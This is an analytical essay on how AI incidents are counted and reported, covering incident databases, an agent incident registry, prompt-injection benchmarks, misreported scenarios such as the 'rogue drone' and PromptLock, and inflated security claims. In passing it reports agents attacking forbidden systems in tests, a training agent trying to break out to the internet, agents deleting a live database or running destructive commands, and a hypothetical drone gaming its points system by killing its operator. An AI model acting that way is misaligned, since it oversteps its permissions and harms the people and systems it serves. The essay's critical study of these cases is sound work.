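OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions it uses for Codex. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise forbidden systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is encouraging, but it compares two hacking tests and doesn't measure how often such events occur per customer session. OpenAI's replay of its employees' past Codex tasks is closer to ordinary use, though it was also a simulation.

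Agents can also misbehave when nobody has asked them to hack anything. On May 8, two months before the breach, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on files the agent could not open, so the agent tried to break through the internal software service to reach the internet.

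## What can counts of AI incidents tell us?

Developers and institutes can count their own tests. In AISI's report, for example, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Outside tests, nobody counts how often an AI system could have done harm. Several public databases record cases where one reportedly did, and journalists often quote their totals, but those totals depend on what each database accepts as an entry and how hard its editors look for incidents.

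### What the databases count

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and editors group documents about the same event under one incident number. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records allegations of harm or near harm, and that editors do not judge whether every allegation is true. Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. Editors record an incident if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot's own safeguard shuts it down.

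The database's editors normally leave out forecasts and proofs of concept, or file them as "issues", a separate category for harm that has not yet occurred. EchoLeak would probably be filed as an issue. The database's total therefore includes both harm and near harm, but few purely hypothetical scenarios. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

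The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The OECD does not verify the articles.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave a single total of about 19,565 "incidents & hazards". Of the 20 entries at the top of its list, ten were incidents and ten were hazards. Eight of the hazards were warnings or forecasts, including Elon Musk's statements in interviews that AI could wipe out humanity, the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes, and a stress test published by the credit-rating agency Fitch. Each of these counts once in the total, the same as a breach of Canadian government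 networks that compromised 125,000 documents.

The risk Musk describes may well be a hazard under the OECD's broad definition. But every new interview about it can add an entry, even if the risk has not changed. Real events can also appear more than once. The OECD says the system is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event. One entry from December 2, 2026, concerns Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books.

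AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent, hand-compiled collection of disputes as well as incidents. According to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, which can occur even if the system harmed nobody.

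*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of over 4,500 reports for AIAAIC and about 5,000 for the AI Incident Database. The second figure is much higher than 1618 because it counts documents, not events. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents and 4,406 media reports in the database in January 2025, or about five reports per incident, so mistaking reports for incidents makes the problem look about five times as large.

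RiskNet, itself built from news, uses a simple test to separate events from opinions. An article counts as an event only if it identifies who was involved, what kind of incident it was and which AI system played a part, and gives a time or a place. Zhang and colleagues keep articles that fail this test as "discussion-level" reports, which would probably include Musk's interviews.

### A rising total as a measure of danger

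Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's "potential to cause harm has become clearer" over the past year. He supported this with figures from the AI Incident Database, where reports of incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's incidents had passed the 2024 total.

Harm from AI probably increased in those years, since far more people were using it and convincing deepfakes had become cheap to make. But the database's total can rise for other reasons. According to Atherton, editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, a 36% increase. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local news to find earlier cases. The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021. He warns readers not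 to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Sorting incidents by the date they happened, as yearly charts do, only partly solves this problem. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database probably undercounts incidents and that its figures for past years may still change.

Even a complete count would not show whether AI had become more dangerous to use. Suppose people use an AI product a million times one year and two million times the next, and the number of incidents goes from 100 to 150. There are 50% more incidents, but the risk per use has fallen by 25%. An official planning help for victims needs to know the number of incidents, while a customer deciding whether to use the product needs to know the risk per use.

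The OECD provides a rough denominator by comparing coverage of AI incidents with all AI news. It reports that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. The share could fall because AI has become safer, or because newspapers are publishing more about other AI topics, such as AI companies' share prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses a more accurate term for what the monitor measures, "proportional media coverage".

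### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed their registry so that users can separate the kinds of events that other totals combine. It contains 487 records of events and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and similar systems, all made public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. The researchers found 602 candidates in incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic work, press reports and court records, then merged 115 duplicates.

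The researchers set aside 52 leads that lacked the retrievable source and supporting quotation required for every record. They also excluded deepfakes, so the registry leaves out many of the scams that are common in the AI Incident Database.

Each record has separate fields for three facts:

- **Realized harm:** whether a real person or organization suffered a real consequence.
- **Route of disclosure:** whether the case became public as an attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a responsible disclosure (in which the finder reports a flaw so that the manufacturer can fix it) or a research demonstration.
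- **Causal role:** whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone only got the AI to produce a response.

The first two fields are closely related:

| Route of disclosure | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
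| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% in the last row depends partly on how much security researchers publish, so it doesn't measure how often AI agent incidents cause harm. If researchers had published twice as much, with harm in the same proportions, the registry would hold 398 responsible disclosures and 172 research demonstrations. Of its 772 records, 189 would involve realized harm, or 24%, even though the attacks in the wild and the failures without an attacker would be the same. If researchers had published nothing, the share would be 179 of 202, or 89%.

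A single prolific researcher can have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues focus much of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 involved realized harm (24%, which matches the figure above only by chance). One research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of these records, none of which involved harm. Without that site, the share of records with realized harm is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

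The mix of records can also make autonomy look like a cause of harm. Among the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records came through disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems. Using the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues calculated what the shares would be if every group had the same mix of routes. The shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups behind this calculation contain only one or two records, so it does not show that autonomy makes no difference.

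The field for causal role is less certain than the other two. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable. Agents acted in 380 records, and a third of those involved harm, but that share could be from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check is weak evidence of whether two people working separately would agree. The search was in English. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as an incident with one victim.

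The researchers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents. They planned a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data. A security company would gain most from a high count of harmful incidents, yet the researchers classified 303 of the 487 records as involving no realized harm. Their conclusion that existing tests leave gaps deserves more suspicion, because they also use the registry to generate their own test scenarios.

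### Why a count gives no rate

Calculating a rate requires a fairly complete count of the events and a count of the occasions on which they could have happened. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has long collected voluntary safety reports and, much like the AI databases, combines several reports of one incident into a single record. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA nonetheless says these reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen in total or to establish a stable trend. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots are willing to report.

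Aviation has reliable death rates. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in fatalities since 1970, adjusted for the distance passengers travel. That calculation is possible because fatal airline crashes rarely go unnoticed and airlines know how far they fly their passengers.

Neither condition holds for AI agents. Victims may not know that anything has happened. Two organizations, for example, learned of Claude's break-ins only when Anthropic contacted them. Mostly, only the companies that run the models know the number of sessions or tasks. They could publish that number alongside their confirmed incidents, sorted by severity. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks had such a denominator, but the replay was a simulation.

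A count alone cannot show that one company's products are safer than another's, and a lack of records is equally poor evidence of safety. A company that encourages researchers to report flaws, and publishes what they find, will have more records than one that discourages reporting. Atherton and McGregor add that a high count may only reflect a large range of products.

A count does set a minimum, though. If the registry's coding is right, agents and other autonomous systems have done damage without an attacker at least 77 times. That is enough to show that such failures are a practical problem, and testers can learn what to look for from the individual records.

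### Do tests cover the failures that happen?

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check the coverage of InjecAgent, the prompt-injection benchmark. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. The researchers divide the places where agents can fail into 12 types, and InjecAgent covers three: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, including agents that ran destructive commands or published something without being told to.

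That comparison overstates the gap. The registry's breakdown implies that 44 of the 92 failures involved autonomous physical machines, which no test of a language-model agent would cover. In another ten, the AI did not itself act. That leaves 38 failures by generative agents, and harm occurred in 34 of them. InjecAgent was also designed to test prompt injection, so it always includes an attacker. It would be a mistake to treat a good score on InjecAgent as evidence that an agent is safe in general, because an agent that ignores every hidden instruction could still delete a live database, as the Replit agent reportedly did. To test for that, developers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the problems it must recover from, without adding hostile content.

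For a broader comparison, Rao and colleagues collected 37,401 mentions of risk from the documentation that developers had published with their models on Hugging Face by July 2024. They compared these mentions with 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
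|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' warnings but 27% of recorded incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of warnings but 24% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. This is a fair criticism of developers on malicious use, but malicious use has a 17% share among researchers, not far below its 22% share of the database. A category's share of a list of risks is also a poor measure of how seriously researchers take it, since one entry may represent years of work.

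The comparison has the same weakness as the registry's overall share, because the percentages for incidents depend on what journalists report and editors collect. News stories about single events rarely cover slow harms such as rising inequality. The comparison also relies on sorting by language models. On the researchers' list, where Rao and colleagues could check the model against human labels, the two agreed in 83% of cases.

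The most striking difference for security is in the third row of the table, where vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them made up 6% of researchers' risks but only 1% of incidents, or about nine cases. Leaks of private information, in the same row, made up 6% of risks and 7% of incidents. Attacks on AI systems may have been rarer than the research suggested, which fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found in 2022. But the database's editors normally exclude attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and the count ended in January 2025, before the cases of prompt injection and agent break-ins described earlier. A company may also never find out that an attacker has fooled its AI model, whereas someone who loses money to a deepfake scam has a reason to go to the police.

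## How does a scenario come to be reported as an event?

Public databases rely on news reports, so they can count a scenario that journalists mistake for an event. A scenario normally starts with a qualifier such as "hypothetical" or "imagine", which makes clear that nothing has happened. Later, someone leaves the qualifier out or puts it where few readers will see it. For three cases from 2023 to 2025, enough information is public to work out roughly where this happened.

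### A drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a military aviation conference in London held by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body. He described an AI-controlled drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After more training taught it not to kill the operator, it attacked the tower that carried the operator's orders.

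Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarized the talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They called the story "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". The Air Force had done no such training. If the quotation is accurate, Hamilton himself failed to say that the scenario was hypothetical, and the writers repeated what they had heard. They could have asked him when the test took place, but they were covering a conference with almost 70 speakers.

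News outlets picked up the summary on June 1. Vice updated its article, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, three times in 11 hours. At 8:37 that evening, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no human had died, presumably because some readers thought someone had. After midnight, they added that the Air Force denied having run the simulation. By 7:30 the next morning, they had added a statement from the society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

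An Air Force spokesperson suggested that people had taken the colonel's comments out of context. His own explanation is more convincing, because "we were training it" is hard to read as a hypothetical in any context.

Some journalists noticed gaps in the story. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was a "Thought Experiment"* pointed out that nobody had said when the test took place or what sort of simulation it was. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of blocking such attacks altogether. These were good reasons to doubt that the test had happened, but the article still treated it as real. When the Air Force issued its denial, The War Zone replied that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida. This was a reasonable objection until Hamilton himself withdrew the story.

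In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact says it cannot verify every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run. But the original source has retracted the claim, so no evidence for it remains.

Hamilton maintained that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know that this was "a plausible outcome". He is right that a thought experiment can expose a badly designed points system that gives a drone a reason to remove its operator. But it can't show whether a real system would discover that strategy, or whether engineers would leave it available. A simulation could have provided some evidence on both questions, so mistaking the thought experiment for a simulation mattered even to readers who understood that nobody had died.

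The correction came quickly but did not reach every version of the story. On June 2, the day the society published it, an Instagram account posted a video of the YouTuber Philip DeFranco telling the original story. Three days later, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's summary on Readwise, a service for saving and annotating articles, has no correction. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* and South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* have accurate headlines, but their web addresses still contain the old claim.

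Some writers had already drawn conclusions from the test. A post on the blog Jabberwocking said the test "demonstrates what can go wrong even in a fairly simple simulation". Its author later added the correction underneath but did not remove the conclusion, even though the correction had removed the evidence for it.

### Three million toothbrushes

The next case does not involve AI, but it was also a scenario reported as an event. On January 30, 2024, the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung reported that criminals had infected three million electric toothbrushes with malicious software. The article said that the toothbrushes all contacted a Swiss company's website at once, in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack that took the site down for four hours and cost millions. In the translation given in Cluley's *The toothbrush DDoS attack*, the article said that the example seemed like a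 Hollywood scenario but "actually happened". It then quoted Stefan Züger of the security company Fortinet, who warned that any device connected to the internet is a potential target.

A week later, Tom's Hardware retold the story in English, and it went viral, according to 404 Media's *The Viral Smart Toothbrush Botnet Story Is Not Real*. Hundreds of outlets repeated it. SecurityWeek noted that some of them specialized in cybersecurity and should have been better placed to question it.

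The story had obvious weaknesses. It gave no date and did not name the company attacked. Graham Cluley, a security blogger, pointed out that Fortinet's publicity staff would have promoted such a discovery widely, yet Fortinet's press archive didn't mention it. Deccan Herald's *Did hackers use 3 million electric toothbrushes for DDoS attack?* added that an electric toothbrush can't connect to the internet on its own.

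Fortinet then said that the toothbrushes had come up in an interview "as an illustration of a given type of attack" and were not based on its research. It blamed translation for blurring the hypothetical and the real. TechRadar's *The mysterious case of the 3 million toothbrushes DDoS attack* reports that the newspaper disputed this the next day, saying that Fortinet had given specific details, including how long the website was down and roughly how much damage resulted, and had withheld the company's name to protect a customer. In the rest of the reply, quoted by Market Realist, the newspaper said that it had sent Fortinet the text before publication and that Fortinet had not objected to the statement that the case was real.

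Translation into English cannot have caused the error, because the German article already presented the attack as real. A misunderstanding during the interview is possible even though the account included specific details, since a speaker can invent a duration and a cost to make an illustration more vivid. But if Fortinet saw the draft, it missed a chance to correct the mistake. The newspaper's account is therefore more persuasive, although it had also published a remarkable claim without a named victim. Without a recording of the interview or the messages about the draft, outsiders can't tell whether Fortinet failed to say that the attack was hypothetical or the newspaper left that out.

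The corrections introduced new errors. Deccan Herald stated as fact that the reporter had misunderstood Fortinet, which the reporter's newspaper denies. Tom's Hardware's *Security firm now says toothbrush DDOS attack didn't happen* (2024) reported that the newspaper claimed Fortinet had "approved" the text, a stronger claim than that Fortinet had not objected to it. TweakTown's *Three million smart toothbrushes infected by malware* kept its false headline and put the correction below it, so anyone who saw only the headline would still get the wrong story. The headline of the correction from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), *3 million smart toothbrushes were not used in a DDoS attack*, ends with "but it could happen".

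### PromptLock

In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check.

According to ESET (2025), PromptLock contained fixed written instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model turned these instructions into short scripts, which PromptLock ran to list the files on a computer, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. PromptLock might also have been meant to destroy data, but that part appeared unfinished.

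The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to VirusTotal. On September 3, after the researchers contacted ESET, the company added a note to the top of its announcement saying that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples.

Unlike Hamilton and the Swiss newspaper, ESET included a qualifier from the start. Its announcement said that nobody had spotted PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or a work in progress. But the claim to a "first" was in the opening sentence and the qualifier came later, so anyone who repeated only the opening would have given the impression that criminals were using PromptLock. "Work in progress" also left open the possibility that criminals were still building it, which was reasonable at the time because a file on VirusTotal does not come with a reliable account of who made it and why.

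After learning where the program came from, ESET maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". This is defensible if ransomware means a kind of program, since the prototype could encrypt files no matter who wrote it. But "case" is a poor word for a prototype that had not been used against anyone, because it suggests that there was a victim.

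The OECD's monitor correctly lists PromptLock as having caused no harm, but still includes it in a combined total of incidents and hazards.

### Where exaggeration enters

In all three cases, the trouble began with the original speaker, the first interview or article, or the company's own announcement, not with the sensational headlines that people often blame. Research on health news has found the same pattern on a much larger scale.

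*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers they described and with 668 news stories on the same research. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration, counting a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper did.

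| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage, so the universities apparently gained little from exaggerating. Bratton and colleagues (2019) found the same link between press releases and news in a later set of British releases.

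Exaggeration sometimes starts in the research paper itself. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz and colleagues (2012) checked 70 press releases about medical trials for "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. They found it in 47% of the press releases and in 40% of the conclusions in the papers' abstracts. A press release was much more likely to contain spin if the abstract did.

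These studies can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because an overconfident scientist might mislead the press officer and the journalist separately. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested whether press releases have this effect in a randomized trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They used 312 press releases from nine press offices. In some, they changed the headline and main claims to match the strength of the evidence, added an explicit caution about cause and effect, or did both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

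When press releases were assigned claims that matched the evidence, 56% of news headlines matched it too, compared with 52% otherwise. The difference is small partly because press officers did not always use the suggested wording. When the researchers sorted the press releases by what they actually said, the figures were 60% and 32%, but this comparison is weaker because it is no longer fully random. In the same analysis, 20% of news stories included a caution if the press release had one, and none did if it had not. Matching claims to the evidence did not appear to reduce coverage, since 55% of press releases were covered either way.

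The figure of zero matters most for security reporting because it suggests that journalists rarely restore a qualifier their source left out, and usually drop one their source included. But the research is about health, where a reporter can compare a press release with a published paper. Reporters had no paper to check in the drone or toothbrush case, and ESET learned of the paper on PromptLock only after making its announcement. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. The problem could therefore be worse in security news, but these studies don't measure it.

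### Lawson's four tactics

In "The Rhetoric of AI Panic" (October 2026), communication researcher Sean Lawson focuses on how writers use such stories. Lawson identifies four tactics in a post by Gary Marcus about AI agents and cyberattacks, and in related news coverage.

| Tactic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflation | Treating several different threats as one | Marcus grouped AI agents in bank accounts with deepfakes and AI's effects on education |
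| Strategic ambiguity | Using wording so vague that readers supply the cause or the damage themselves | Marcus used words such as "ominously" and "mayhem" without specifying the harm |
| Appropriation | Using the fear that one event has caused to raise concern about a different threat | Officials marked the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks with warnings about AI |
| Determinism | Presenting a possible future as certain | An engineering professor said that people should "absolutely expect" more attacks because of AI |

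An extreme form of appropriation, which Lawson calls turning fact into fiction, is to blame a real event on the feared technology without evidence.

Two of these tactics, conflation and determinism, also appear in the earlier stories. Vice's drone article conflated different problems when it described a lawyer who had submitted a chatbot's invented court cases, and a man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, as "instances of AI going rogue". Neither chatbot had disobeyed anyone, and a remedy for careless lawyers would not help a drone operator. ESET presented criminals' growing use of AI as inevitable by discussing it under the heading "Bound to happen".

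Lawson developed his approach in work on US cybersecurity policy. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), he examined what Myriam Dunn Cavelty had called "cyber-doom scenarios", hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack disables power, banking or transport, and the economy or society then collapses. In one from 2010, an attack destroys or seriously disrupts all US infrastructure within 15 minutes and kills thousands of people. The futurist Alvin Toffler had warned in 1994 that terrorists could shut down the whole banking system from abroad.

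Writers also used real attacks to support these scenarios. After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, the speaker of its parliament compared the attacks to a nuclear explosion, saying "I see the same thing". A scientist at NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia later described their immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could bring down critical infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse. Military theorists of the 1920s had wrongly expected bombing to paralyze industrial countries almost at once, because modern economies were so interconnected. Research on blackouts and natural disasters also suggested to Lawson that societies are far more resilient than such theories assume.

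Sean Lawson was already criticizing conflation in 2011, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011). In a later book chapter, he named conflation and the strategic use of ambiguity as tactics for "selling fear of cyber-doom". He applied the idea of appropriation to AI in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), and discussed determinism in *The Day After 2* (2026), an article on AI companies that were rehearsing for the "day after" a catastrophic attack. In that article, he complains that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Because serious people have imagined a disaster, readers conclude that those people must have reason to expect one.

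Lawson's last point is the most useful because it explains how a scenario can mislead even if everyone keeps the qualifier. A report that a company has rehearsed for a blackout accurately describes a real event, but that event is a meeting. To judge the risk of a blackout, a reader needs to know what the company had learned about attackers and power grids before the rehearsal.

The four tactics are less useful as a test of honesty. "Strategic" implies that a writer is being vague on purpose, but a careful writer also uses "may" when the facts are unclear. Different threats sometimes belong together because they share a cause. Lawson calls an Associated Press report on the French refrigeration attack a "textbook case" of appropriation, yet the AP told readers plainly that AI's role was unclear. He also analyzes texts rather than readers, so his case study does not show how many people were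 misled.

Lawson's skepticism can also go too far. On October 14, 2026, he recalled a 1996 exercise by the research organization RAND in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks, and commented that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in its war with the United States. Days earlier, hackers had spoiled food across France in the attack that France would later blame on Iran. The damage fell far short of social collapse, which fits his argument about resilience, but RAND had correctly identified Iran as willing to attack civilian systems.

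### Can frightening scenarios help people prepare?

Defenders of vivid scenarios say that people ignore dry warnings and prepare only for what they can picture. Their best example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Lawson himself reports that Ronald Reagan saw the film before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views on nuclear war. Lawson also accepts that planning for uncertain events is necessary.

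Planners also need scenarios for severe events that have no precedent. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Carnegie Endowment (2022) proposed adding a "most dangerous" set of cyber scenarios to a baseline of more likely risks. The severe scenarios went beyond observed trends but had to start from an assessment of Russia's capabilities and intentions. This is a threat model in the sense used for EchoLeak, and readers can question its assumptions.

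Waiting for proof of a threat can be dangerous. In *Cyber-threats*, Dunn Cavelty quotes the security scholar Barry Buzan, who warns that setting the threshold for a response too low "risks paranoia", while setting it too high may keep a country from preparing for a major assault until it is too late.

Research on fear gives the defenders some support. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totaling more than 27,000 participants, and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior (a standardized difference of 0.29). The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. But most of this research is about health. For cybersecurity, Renaud and Dupuis, in *Cyber security fear appeals*, found disagreement over whether such messages help at all.

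Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that constant talk of catastrophe distracts from risks that organizations already face and could act on. It also warns that such talk helps Russia by making Western countries look vulnerable. The toothbrush story gives this second point some support. According to TechRadar, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found the story circulating as propaganda in Russian Telegram channels, though this does not show that it persuaded anyone.

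These arguments concern the value of scenarios, and none of them requires presenting a scenario as an event. Reagan knew he was watching a film, and a company can plan for an attack by household devices without believing that three million toothbrushes have carried one out. In the trial of press releases, the cautious ones got as much news coverage as the others, which gives some reason to doubt that a false report would attract more attention than an honest scenario.

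### Why the stories stick

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event*, asked people shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Participants then tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had a similar result.

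Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that imagining an experience can affect behavior too. They visited households in Arizona and either described the benefits of cable television or asked residents to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of those who had imagined the benefits signed up, compared with about 20% of the others.

In a later experiment, Levi and Pryor (1987) asked people to imagine the outcome of a presidential debate. People changed their predictions when they thought of reasons why a candidate would win, but not when they only pictured that candidate winning. These experiments predate the routine registration of study plans, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If reasons are what matter, the drone story was well suited to persuade, because the points system explains why the drone would turn on its operator. None of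 these experiments tested whether people came to believe that the imagined event had already happened.

Mistaking a remembered scenario for an event is a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. A reader who heard about a scenario in a discussion of what might go wrong may later remember the scenario but not the discussion, and assume it was in the news. Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories of fabricated political events*, showed 5,269 people descriptions and pictures of three real political events and one invented one. About half said they remembered the invented event happening, and 27% said they had seen it on the news.

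Murphy and colleagues (2019) found something similar before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, when almost half of their 3,140 participants reported remembering at least one of two invented news stories. Both results may overstate the problem because the volunteers had just seen the false material in what looked like a genuine survey, and some may have said "I remember" when they meant that the material sounded plausible.

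Other psychologists have looked for a "sleeper effect", in which a message from an unreliable source becomes more persuasive as people forget where they heard it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) failed to find it in seven attempts. Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) later showed that it could appear reliably under certain conditions, mainly when people learned after reading a message that they should discount it. Readers of the drone and toothbrush stories who saw a correction were in that position, because it reached them after they had taken in the details.

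Even people who remember a correction may keep using the claim it corrected. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire, although they could recall the correction.

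This result has held up well in later research, but the remaining influence may be small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the false claim's influence entirely. Corrections also do not usually backfire. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably strengthened the false belief. Editors therefore have good reason to correct a story prominently, even if some readers will continue to believe part of the original.

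The wording of the correction also matters. In Johnson and Seifert's experiments, fewer participants relied on the paint and gas when the correction offered another cause, such as arson. Readers who are told only that the drone test did not happen are left wondering why a colonel described it. Adding that he was recounting a thought experiment in the past tense gives them an explanation.

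## How do companies present possible threats as present ones?

Security vendors and AI developers can both profit from frightening claims about how attackers might use AI. Such claims may persuade customers to buy a vendor's protection, or investors to believe that a developer's model is powerful.

### The paper on AI-driven ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. Its subtitle begins "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". It is a working paper from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research program at MIT's business school. Two of its four authors work at MIT, and the other two work at Safe Security, a company that sells AI software for estimating cyber risk.

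The percentage comes from a table of eight criminal groups that the researchers call "AI-enabled". Together these groups carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. The researchers do not define "AI-enabled" or say who recorded the attacks. They seem to start explaining how they chose a longer list of AI-using groups, but the sentence introducing the list breaks off in the middle.

The researchers then counted every attack by an "AI-enabled" group as an AI attack. Even if all eight groups had used AI, that would not show that AI played a part in each attack. If a gang carried out 100 attacks and asked a chatbot to translate one ransom note, this method would count all 100 as AI attacks.

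The problem is worst for LockBit, which accounts for 815 of the attacks. LockBit supplies ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) explains that these affiliates are largely unconnected, so their methods vary significantly. One affiliate's use of AI is therefore poor evidence that the others use it.

The 2,811 attacks also appear to leave out most ransomware groups. A later table in the paper covers ten groups, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Two of the ten, Play and Medusa, are missing from the "AI-enabled" table and had 539 attacks between them. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the other eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. The researchers call all ten "AI-associated", and by that label the share should be 100%. Beside a chart, they make a different claim, that the top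 ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks.

The paper words its main finding in at least three ways:

| Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Attacks "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" | The attackers had used AI for something |
| More than 80% of incidents involve "AI used by the most prominent ransomware groups" | AI played a part in the attacks |
| "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" | AI was the main force behind the attacks |

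The last version is in the executive summary, which a busy manager is most likely to read.

### What the paper's sources reported

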